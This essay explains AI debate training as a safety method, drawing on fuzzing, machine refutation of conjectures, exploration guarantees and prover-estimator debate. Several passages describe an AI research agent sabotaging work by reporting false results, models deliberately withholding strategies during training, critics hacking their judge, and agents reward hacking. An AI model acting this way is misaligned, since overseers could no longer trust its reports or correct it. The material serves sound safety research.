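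A fuzzer can reach faulty code without finding the fault. *FGo* (2023) cites an analysis of fuzzing benchmarks in which coverage correlated strongly with the number of bugs found, but the fuzzer with the best coverage didn't reliably find the most bugs.

### A flaw that survived years of fuzzing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's software uses to play video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the code fails only when one count reaches an extreme value that real files never approach. A fuzzer that tracks only which lines have run would mark this line as covered after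 its first run.

The model found the flaw with a different kind of search, in which it read the source code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test its guess. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. They assigned each copy a different file so that the copies wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. They then used Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal uses of memory, to confirm or reject each find. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

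That total is the right measure of cost, because no one knows in advance which run will succeed. In a similar search of the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but the thousand runs together cost almost $20,000.

Anthropic is describing its own product, and it didn't test what another $10,000 of fuzzing would have found. But the flaw itself is well confirmed. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the FFmpeg project thanked Anthropic for working patches. Carlini and colleagues point out that people have audited such programs so often that nearly all the easy bugs are gone. The remaining bugs are therefore ones that earlier methods were bad at finding.

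### Estimating what a search has missed

A search that finds nothing still puts a limit on what it missed. If each try succeeds with probability p, N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\;\Rightarrow\;p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 tries without a find, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time. The 160 failed critiques in the worked example rule out only rates above about 1.9%.

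This rule ignores everything the tries did turn up. A second estimate uses it. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats testing as an ecologist treats a survey of species. Each input belongs to one or more kinds, such as the part of the code it reaches, and the question is how likely the next input is to show a kind no one has seen yet. The answer comes from the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

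$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of tries and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 25 kinds have appeared exactly once in 10,000 tries, the estimate is 25/10,000, or 1/400, so about one of the next 400 tries should produce a new kind.

To see why the formula works, suppose each try shows one kind, and imagine moving any one of the 10,000 tries to the end. It would show a new kind there only if no other try showed that kind. This is true of exactly 25 tries, so a try moved to the end shows a new kind 0.25% of the time.

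*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how this limits the risk from undiscovered errors. If no input has caused an error yet, an input that did would show a new kind, so the chance of an error on the next try is at most the chance of a new kind. In the example, 3/N gives a tighter limit (0.0003) than Good-Turing (0.0025). But 3/N covers only failures that the tester can detect, whereas Good-Turing covers all unseen behaviour, including errors that cause no crash. Good-Turing can also be too optimistic, because its estimate is zero when every kind has appeared at least twice, while the 3/N bound is still 0.0003.

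Both methods assume that the tries are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption whenever it adds an input to its pool, because it then generates different inputs. Both methods also describe only the inputs that the search would generate. If the five million runs of the FFmpeg line had been independent draws, the 3/N rule would have put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million. That bound could have been correct, and someone could still have deliberately built a file that triggered the flaw.

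### Refuting conjectures by machine

Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, often include tools that look for counterexamples so that users don't spend weeks trying to prove something false. In the proof assistant Isabelle, Quickcheck tries a statement on small or random values, and Nitpick searches for small finite structures that break it. Tools like these work when a counterexample is small or common. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for the first 40 values but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1681, or 41 × 41. Trying the numbers in order finds this quickly.

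Trying every candidate doesn't work when there are too many. There are more than a billion connected graphs (networks of points joined by lines) with just 11 points, according to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023). In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), Wagner refuted several conjectures about graphs and similar objects with reinforcement learning that started with no knowledge of the problems. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), a survey, explains his method. A neural network builds many graphs, making one choice at a time, such as whether to join two particular points, and a program scores each graph. Training makes the network more likely to build graphs like the top few percent, and the process repeats. One of Wagner's runs, on graphs with 30 points, took a few days.

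The score makes this possible. If the conjecture is that some quantity never falls below a limit, the quantity itself can serve as the score. A graph that comes close to violating the conjecture then scores better than one that satisfies it easily. The search can therefore learn from the best few percent of every batch, even if none of the graphs is a counterexample. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* reports that two Monte Carlo search methods later refuted one of the same conjectures within seconds. The score and the exact check probably contributed more to Wagner's success than the neural network did.

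In 2026, language models refuted much better-known conjectures. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A line of points gives n − 1 such pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

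In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. If such a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture says that another polynomial map must undo it. The counterexample is short:

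$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle within about a day of the announcement. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits others with an infinite family of such maps and a geometric explanation, and uses these to produce counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

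The announcement credited Alpöge's friend Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, so it is unclear how much of the search the model did alone. Mathematicians also disagree about how hard the search was. *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, in The Week, quotes Andrew Blumberg, who thinks machines should be good at this kind of search because there are many polynomials and a machine can check them quickly. Terence Tao disagrees with the idea of a blind search. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, he points out that the determinant of such a map could be a polynomial of degree 18 whose non-constant coefficients must all cancel, which gives 1,329 equations. The map's three polynomials have degree seven or less, so each has at most 120 coefficients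 to adjust, or 360 in all. With so many more equations than coefficients, trying polynomials at random was very unlikely to work, so some idea about structure probably guided the search.

A smaller case shows how an exact check helps a person keep a model searching. *A layman's guide to the ancient but basic maths problem* (Happy Mag) reports that Dmitry Rybin, co-founder of an AI company, asked GPT-5.6 Pro to refute a conjecture about the cost of sending deliveries through a network without splitting them. The model succeeded on the fourth prompt. Its counterexample is a network with seven points and three deliveries, where the best plan costs 58 if deliveries can be split and at least 60 if they can't. There are only eight combinations of routes, so a person can check them all by hand.

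### Refutations that no one had written down

None of these refutations appeared in human-written text before a machine found them, but many of their parts did. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, conclude that the model's argument relies on ideas from earlier work by number theorists. Erdős's grid uses complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are whole numbers. The model replaced them with larger number systems, called number fields, and let the size of these systems grow without limit while holding other quantities fixed. Number theorists already knew how to construct suitable sequences of fields. Tao similarly rebuilt the Jacobian counterexample by multiplying simple polynomials, but only after its discovery.

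Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, thinks people missed the first result because a good mathematician had to do four unlikely things: spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant theory well enough to see that it applied. Sawin adds that the search gave no hint of progress. The natural first step, replacing Erdős's numbers with one other fixed number field, gives the same bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests trying a whole sequence of them. The unit-distance problem therefore had no score like the one that guided Wagner's search. The model solved it even though it was more like the four-byte comparison in a single step.

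Timothy Gowers, another contributor, suggests a way to measure how hard such a find is. He asks how many bits of hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

because an expert with no hints could try all 2^k possible ones. A refutation that a critic writes once in 10,000 attempts corresponds to about 13 bits, since 2^13 is 8,192. Gowers thinks the unit-distance disproof needed a fairly short sequence of hints, and that the first would have been to look for a counterexample.

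That first hint can provide more than one bit. For a mathematician who gave the conjecture only a 2% chance of being false, learning that it was false would provide 5.6 bits, which is like having one-fiftieth as many possibilities to search. Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove it. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. Debate gives a critic this hint automatically, because its role is to argue that the answer is wrong. This is an advantage over asking a model for its opinion, although the critic gets the same hint when the answer is true.

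These successes may overstate what a critic can find. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the *Remarks* that one correct proof doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. Daniel Litt notes there that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. The results also came from finished models working on hard problems without a 100-word limit, so they can't settle whether reinforcement learning reaches outputs that the base model never writes. They do show that a model can find a refutation that appears in no human text if it knows the parts.

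### What a debate critic lacks

The searches differ in how they confirm a find and in what guides them before they have one:

| Search | What confirms a find | What guides the search before a find |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A crash or a memory error | New code reached |
| Wagner's graph search | A calculation on the graph | How close a graph comes to breaking the conjecture |
| Unit-distance disproof | Experts, then a proof assistant | Very little, by Sawin's account |
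| Debate critic | The judge's votes | The judge's votes |

A longer search does no harm when an exact check can reject false finds. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they sent to the makers of Firefox were real. If the judge is fallible, a longer search produces more false finds along with more real ones. In the earlier example of a judge that errs once in 100 debates, the critic won about 100 debates undeservedly for each one it won with the refutation, and searching longer doesn't improve that ratio. A second judge whose mistakes were independent would reduce the 100 to about one, but a second copy of the same judge would probably repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

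A judge that misses true critiques, as the Gemini judge may have done, also weakens the 3/N rule. If the judge accepts a refutation only a fraction d of the time, each try produces a confirmed find with probability pd, so the bound on p becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{Nd}$$

With d = 0.1, 10,000 critiques without a confirmed refutation rule out only rates above 0.003, ten times the usual bound.

Judging a critique also takes longer than running a program. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second can try 30,000 in half a minute. A person who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 critiques would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A language-model judge is much faster, but a weak one makes the false finds more likely.

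Arguments also have no equivalent of code coverage. A program has a fixed list of lines and branches, and a fuzzer can record which ones have run. Counting the steps of an answer that a critic has attacked has the same weakness as line coverage in FFmpeg, because a critic can attack a step thousands of times without naming its flaw.

The Good-Turing estimate depends on the same choice. In the earlier invented example, sorting the 64 critiques from before training by step gave five kinds, and the rarest appeared four times. No kind appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero, even though the library version may never have come up. If a developer counted every different wording as a new kind, all 64 critiques would probably be unique, and the estimate would be 64/64, or 100%. A useful count falls between these extremes and groups critiques that make the same point, though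 a person or a model has to judge which ones do. The estimate also applies only to a frozen critic, because training keeps changing what the critic writes.

Finally, a critique has to persuade a judge who may not understand the subject. Anyone could check the Jacobian counterexample by putting three points into a formula, without understanding why it worked. Tao explained that two days later. The unit-distance disproof was harder to check, and OpenAI had to find mathematicians who knew the relevant number theory. Victor Wang, one of them, says it helped that the final argument took only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, with two earlier results taken as given. The statements of those two results were compared with the original papers by hand, so even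 this check relied partly on people reading mathematics correctly. Wood expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Likewise, a critic that learns to hack its judge will often find it easier to convince the judge of a flaw than to find a real one.

Some critiques are close to counterexamples because the judge can check them directly. If the critic points out that production runs a different library version, the judge can look up the version, just as a programmer can run an input that crashes a program. Other critiques only work if the judge follows an explanation, such as why a step in a derivation needs an assumption that doesn't hold. Fuzzing and theorem proving give reason for optimism about finding the first kind of critique, but much less about finding the second. Since a proposer learns to avoid lies that lose, debate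 training would tend to leave lies whose refutations the judge can't check quickly.

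## Exploration guarantees and ways to widen the search

Debate training can support a claim that an AI system is safe only if its developer has evidence that lies aren't surviving because their refutations never came up. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sketched what the whole argument for safety would look like. Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, spends perhaps 12 hours on a question from the developers and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main risk they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument that it won't has four claims:

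1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by playing in any other way.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment, because debate training continues on the agent's real work.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes, because effective sabotage would take many bad actions.

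If the first claim is false, the other three give little protection. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions for each paper. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the agent takes ten bad actions in about one in ten million papers. If the critic has been missing a common kind of flaw and the true rate is 2%, the agent takes ten in more than 99% of papers. Continued training wouldn't lower the rate, since nothing about deployment would make the critic start raising a flaw it had never raised before.

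Buhl and colleagues would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them. Repetition helps when the critic finds the flaw fairly often. Over 20 debates, a critic that writes the refutation 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of catching the flaw, while one that writes it once in 10,000 debates would have a 0.2% chance.

### What would support the first claim

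Buhl and colleagues break the first claim into three parts. They expect a mathematical proof to show that a pair of debaters with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium. Diminishing returns from training would then suggest that a particular run has settled at a local equilibrium. The third part, that this local equilibrium is close to a global one, has the least support.

Diminishing returns from training are weak evidence that the debaters have explored enough. DeepMind's Gemini debaters levelled off below the accuracy that the same model reached when it trained on known answers, and Kenton and colleagues list the reason as an open question. Proofs that gradient descent converges efficiently don't settle the matter either. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about UK AISI's approach, notes that these proofs exist for convex problems, where every local optimum is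 also global. Training a neural network is not a convex problem.

Buhl and colleagues' best evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time comes from tabular games, which are small enough to list every strategy and its payoff. A computer can solve the relevant kind of tabular game in time proportional to its size. Debate is not tabular, and they suspect that finding its equilibrium may take much longer, because a model that knows something by intuition might need a very large tree of arguments to prove it. They think the most likely obstacle is a model that deliberately withholds strategies during training, though they call this "mostly a hunch." UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* also lists such withholding as a research concern.

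To close the gap, they require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the trained debaters are not missing much reward from strategies they haven't tried. They say they don't know how to get one and call this a major gap in their argument. In its wider plans, UK AISI names exploration as one of three problems that alignment methods must solve together. The other two are judging work that people can't easily check and ruling out harmful patterns in the errors that remain.

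### Evidence that a critic isn't missing much

Buhl and colleagues offer several early ideas for an exploration guarantee. They strongly expect that developers will need new methods for studying a model's internal workings, though three of their ideas require only its outputs and rewards. UK AISI listed those three as open empirical problems in a research agenda from the same month.

A developer could train a second model, an exploration predictor, to estimate how much more reward a debater would earn if it searched further. The developer would search extensively on some questions, record how much the best reward improved, and train the predictor on the results. The predictor could then flag other questions where the debaters had probably stopped searching too early.

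The training data contain only the gains that some search found. Suppose 1,000 false answers each have a refutation, and the critic writes it 1% of the time for 600 of them and 0.01% of the time for the other 400. A search with 300 critiques per answer finds about 95% of the easier refutations but only 3% of the harder ones. The training data would then label about 388 of the 400 harder cases as having nothing left to find, and the predictor would learn to be confident that no refutation remains for the lies that matter most. A developer could detect this by testing the predictor on false answers with known refutations.

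Best-of-N sampling from a trusted model, usually a weaker one that the developer understands better, doesn't require training a predictor. If the best of the trusted model's 64 critiques scores higher than the trained critic's usual one, the trained critic is missing reward that a modest search could find. If it doesn't, the trusted model may be unable to produce the refutation either, or may write it too rarely for it to appear in 64 samples.

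Best-of-N can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the trusted model writes 64 critiques, each of which would win 20% of the judge's votes in the long run, and the judge votes eight times on each. By luck alone, the highest-scoring critique will win about 57% of its eight votes on average. The developer has to collect new votes on that critique before comparing it with the trained critic's critique. Arcadia Alignment's experiments used best-of-N to imitate debate training, but they had no trained critic to compare with the search, so they didn't test best-of-N as an exploration guarantee.

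The third idea is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic, as in the best-response test that exposed weaknesses in KataGo. A critic that starts from the same weights can miss the same refutations, and it also has to train long enough to find them. In the one-logit model, 1,000 more units of training would raise p only from 0.0001 to 0.00011, and the proposer's reward would look unchanged.

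Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test with a frozen Gemini proposer, but they rewarded the critic according to the known answers instead of for winning, so their results don't show how much a best-response critic could gain.

The other two ideas use the weights directly. A heuristic explanation is an argument, based on a model's internal structure and less strict than a proof, for why the model behaves as it does. Buhl and colleagues hope that such explanations could distinguish a critic that has reached equilibrium from one that has failed to explore. For the pull request, the explanation might show that the critic compares the two library versions, finds no mismatch and moves on. It would be a warning sign if the explanation instead showed that nothing about versions affects what the critic writes.

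An explanation could account for 99.9% of what the critic writes and still leave out the computation that produces one rare objection. A developer would also need to know which missing computation to look for, and if they knew that, they could probably write the refutation themselves. UK AISI's agenda calls it unclear whether this kind of interpretability will scale to advanced models.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how a model would respond to slightly different training data. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how the shape of the loss around a trained network affects learning. If adding a little of some kind of data would raise the debater's reward by an unusual amount, the original training probably missed something.

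The one-logit model shows how such a test could mislead. The critic's probability p of writing the refutation changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as its logit changes, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. When the refutation is rare, a small change in the logit therefore has almost no effect on reward, and the critic looks as if it were at equilibrium. Raising the logit by 10 would increase p from 0.01% to 69%, but a test of small changes wouldn't reveal that. Measuring the change in the logarithm of p would reveal it, because that change stays large when p is small, but the developer would have to know which text to measure.

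All five kinds of evidence also depend on the judge. With those that measure reward, a new way to fool the judge will look like a missed opportunity. Buhl and colleagues warn that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve outcomes when the reward is bad.

### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote their argument with prover-estimator debate in mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed this protocol to handle obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. Alice, the prover, first says whether a claim is true, and Bob, the estimator, then estimates the probability that it is.

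In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She offers subclaims that would settle it, and Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true. The protocol samples a set of true and false subclaims from that distribution, and a fixed rule determines what they imply for the current claim. Alice earns reward if the result differs, on average, from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted. She then chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's, which gives him an incentive to keep his probabilities consistent with one another and with the human's judgment.

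Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob has to name the false one and will usually guess wrong. Here, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction. Whichever subclaim she chooses, he has given it a 90% chance of being true, so if it is true, he is off by only 10 points. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point.

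The protocol might also make exploration easier. The pull-request critic has to write one unlikely sentence about library versions. If Alice must include "production runs the documented version" among her subclaims, Bob only has to write a lower number next to it. This works only if the rule for combining subclaims rejects arguments that leave out the version. Otherwise, Bob has no subclaim to doubt and the lie goes unexposed.

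Alice has to explore too, because the guarantee that an honest prover can win requires a stable argument, whose conclusion can't change greatly when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the supportive studies must be flawed to overturn the majority. This gives a stability number ρ of 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a ρ of 10. Alice needs only one stable argument, but training can reward it only if she writes it. If she never does, the protocol tends to reject a true answer, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke its main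 theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

### How close to equilibrium is close enough

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other then plays a best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can answer the subclaims and has stable arguments, she answers almost every question correctly at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. They have Alice commit first because their proof constructs a strong Bob by repeatedly using a fixed Alice against herself. But training usually changes both players at once.

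They also say that a developer could tell whether training had succeeded by looking at Alice's average payoff, V. This would be very useful, because it doesn't require known answers. But the calculation needs Bob to be close to a best response. Let β be how much lower Alice's payoff would be against a best-response Bob than against the trained one. Adding β to their theorem gives a lower limit on c, the share of Alice's answers that are correct:

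$$c\;\ge\;\rho^{\,d+1}\,(V-\eta-\beta)$$

Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. An honest Alice with stable arguments can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If η and β are zero, that payoff proves that all her answers are correct.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/256, or about 0.004, where the largest reward in the last round is 1. If the trained Bob falls short of a best response by 0.004, the limit drops to zero, and an Alice who always lies could earn as much as an honest one is guaranteed. To guarantee that 90% of answers are correct, η and β together must stay below 0.0004. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5 from one debate to the next, measuring an average to within 0.0004 would take about 1.6 million debates, and that would measure V, not β. With ρ = 10, the margins would be about 40 times smaller.

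Bob's strategy could also require a lot of computation. The theorem's upper bound on his computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about 33,000 for five and over a billion for ten. The bound applies to the strategy in the proof, and a trained model might do as well with much less computation.

### A first attempt with language models

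Guan and Hou trained a small Llama prover on this protocol, but it barely changed from its base model. Two stronger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final subclaims in place of a human.

The estimator had an easier task than it would have in a real debate, because Guan and Hou trained it directly on the stronger models' verdicts about which subclaims were true instead of making it learn by winning. The penalty was the squared error of its probability. Its accuracy still stayed around 60% with no upward trend. In a sample debate from a run with three billion parameters, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims in that debate had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so even a well-calibrated estimator would have learned little about the answer from them.

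Larger models didn't solve the problem. In runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models, the estimator's error still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 iterations. The prover trained only once every five iterations, so it received about 24 updates.

Guan and Hou report no final-answer accuracy and did not test obfuscated arguments, so their results don't show whether the protocol stops such arguments. They suggest first checking whether the stronger models' verdicts are reliable, then training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and then freezing it while the prover learns. After that, they would train both together and add tests with hidden flaws.

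### Changing what the critic gets to try

A developer who can't prove that the search was wide enough can still widen it. Telling a model to explore is easy, but the effect may not last. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study of agents in simple grid-based games, tested a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first but returned to the same unsafe behaviour once it found a high-reward shortcut. In the same study, a small entropy bonus had no visible effect and a large one made the output incoherent.

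Leagues of past opponents preserve refutations that a critic has already found. Other methods add something that the debaters' own sampling might never produce:

| Method | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted lies | False answers whose flaw the developer knows | Writing realistic errors |
| Demonstrated refutations | The missing argument itself | Someone who already knows the argument |
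| Checkable faults | A reward that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion | An external check, and faults that it can test |
| A different model family | Another model's habits and knowledge | Training a second model of similar strength |
| Tools | Facts that the critic can look up or compute | Access to the relevant systems, and time to use them |

### Planted lies

To plant a lie, a developer takes an answer and inserts a known error, such as a call to a function that the production version of a library doesn't have. This works even if no one can check the rest of the answer, because the inserted error is enough to make the answer false. The developer can then reward the critic for naming that specific error, which a generic attack wouldn't mention.

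Planted lies also make a careful critic more competitive. In the earlier example, a careful critic won more debates than a generic one only if fewer than two-thirds of the answers were correct. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, one planted lie for every five of its own answers lowers the correct share to two-thirds, and a higher rate of planted lies would favour the careful critic. The proposer should not train on debates about planted lies, because it didn't write those answers.

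They also make it possible to measure how likely a critic is to write a very rare refutation. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a developer who knows the refutation can calculate the probability of a particular wording in one pass through the model, without waiting for the critic to produce it. This gives a lower bound on the critic's chance of making the refutation, since it could make the same point in other words. Adding up the probabilities of many wordings gives a better bound.

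The weakness is that planted errors may differ from the proposer's own. If the developer always changes one number in an otherwise polished answer, the critic may learn to spot edited text, much as KataGo learned too narrow a defence from the ring positions added to its games. The developer would need to draw planted errors from several sources and keep some kinds out of training to test whether the critic's skill transfers.

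### Demonstrated refutations

A demonstration gives the critic the missing argument and trains it to write the same thing. This avoids the slow start of reinforcement learning. In the one-logit model, imitation moves the logit at a rate proportional to 1 − p, without the extra factor of p, because the refutation is in every training example. With a learning rate of 1, the time to reach even odds is

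$$T_{\text{imitate}}=\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}+\frac{1-2p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Starting at p₀ = 0.0001, imitation takes about 10 units of time, compared with about 10,000 for reinforcement learning. The developer can also stop imitation early. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.1 by imitation takes about 7 units, and reinforcement learning can do the rest in about 13 more.

Arnesen and colleagues started their debaters' training with demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues used a teacher's solutions to widen the range of mathematics problems a model could solve. Neither experiment measured how often a critic found a specific missing refutation.

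Demonstrations require someone who knows the refutation. A stronger model could supply it for a weaker debater, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. People can demonstrate refutations only for lies they can already expose, but debate is meant for lies they can't. Demonstrations would therefore have to teach a general habit, such as checking which version is in use, that carries over to harder cases.

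### Critics that name a checkable fault

In *RLAC*, an external validator tests each fault the critic names. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The generator wrote programs and short biographies, and the validator checked disputed facts in the biographies against Wikipedia.

Checking only the points that the critic doubts saves a lot of work. For eight-sentence biographies by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, 88.9% of the stated facts were correct after about 77,000 checks, compared with 86.7% after about 439,000 when every fact was checked. But the saving depends on the critic finding important errors. At the start of training it often challenged minor or correct facts, and the share of correct facts briefly fell from 65.3% to 64.1%.

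*RLAC* also compares different critics and validators for a smaller Qwen model:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random answers | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The fixed critic gave the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the generator learned to state fewer facts overall. With the trained critic, the generator stated more correct facts than before and less than half as many incorrect ones. When the validator gave random verdicts, the same game left the model slightly worse than no training, which shows that the gain depends on accurate checking.

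In programming, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This is evidence that a critic can keep finding faults as its opponent changes. It isn't an exploration guarantee, because the figure doesn't measure errors that the tests missed.

Exact checks remove the judge's errors from the reward, but they don't help the critic find faults it has never considered. In the biography task, the critic made four attempts per answer and trained on pairs in which one attempt found a fault and another didn't. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any fault, 99.6% of answers produce no such pair, so the critic learns nothing from them.

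### An opponent with different habits

If both debaters start from the same model, they tend to miss the same arguments. A critic from another developer's model might write the missing refutation more often. Suppose the first model would write it once in 10,000 critiques and the second once in 100. If each writes four of the eight critiques of an answer, at least one contains the refutation about 4% of the time, compared with 0.08% if the first model writes all eight.

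The first model wouldn't learn the refutation directly, since policy-gradient training reinforces only a model's own outputs. But the second model would, so the proposer would start losing debates when it told the lie. This may be enough, because users see only the proposer's answers. The developer could also use the second model's winning critiques as demonstrations for the first.

*Competitive Cross-Model RL with Implicit Rival Grading of Reasoning* (2026) describes Agon, a partial solution. One model drafts a solution, and a second reads a summary of it, without the final answer, before solving the problem itself. The second model earns reward for a correct answer and a bonus for succeeding where the first failed. The two swap roles at every step. On hard mathematics problems with Qwen3 models, Agon reached roughly twice the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. An untrained pair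 working through the problems together gained only about an eighth as much, although Agon's pair also used two passes per answer.

Agon's two models, however, share one frozen base model, each adding its own small set of adjustments, called an adapter. The adapters have different starting points and training updates. Together they add only about 2% to the number of parameters, but both inherit the base model's knowledge and many of its habits. The experiment also used known answers and had no judge to persuade. The Agon paper leaves pairs from different families to future work, including whether two such models would differ enough to be useful.

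Using a second model family means the debaters are no longer guaranteed to be equally strong, as they are when they share weights. A much weaker critic couldn't expose the proposer's lies, and a much stronger one might win almost every debate, whether or not the proposer's answer was true. A developer could give the weaker side more attempts to compensate, but would have to keep adjusting the number as both models trained.

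### Tools that test claims

A tool can let the critic find a flaw without first suspecting it. Without one, the pull-request critic must suspect a version mismatch and assert it. With access to the production system, it can look up the version as a routine step. Suppose it checks the version in 1% of reviews and reports a mismatch 90% of the times it sees one. It then refutes the lie in 0.9% of debates, 90 times as often as a critic that mentions the mismatch once in 10,000 debates. Over 160 debates, the chance of at least one refutation rises from 1.6% to 76%.

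The result of a lookup is also easier to judge than an argument. A tool that ran the program and a slow but correct version of it on the same input would have corrected both miscalculated tests in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the one that won the debate and the one that missed the flaw.

*RLAC* used such tools, but its validator ran them after the critic had named a fault, so they confirmed objections without helping the critic find them. Claude Mythos Preview was closer to a critic with tools when it searched for security flaws, since it could run a program to test each guess, but it worked without a proposer or a judge.

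Tools also create problems. A critic that can run code in a production system could damage it, so the developer would need to build a safe copy and keep it up to date. If the copy has a different library version from the real system, a test run there could wrongly support the lie. Debaters could also learn to choose tests that make their side look good, so the opponent needs the chance to run its own. And many research claims have no quick test. A critic could rerun an experiment to check a reported number, but rerunning it wouldn't show whether the experiment was a sensible way to answer the question.
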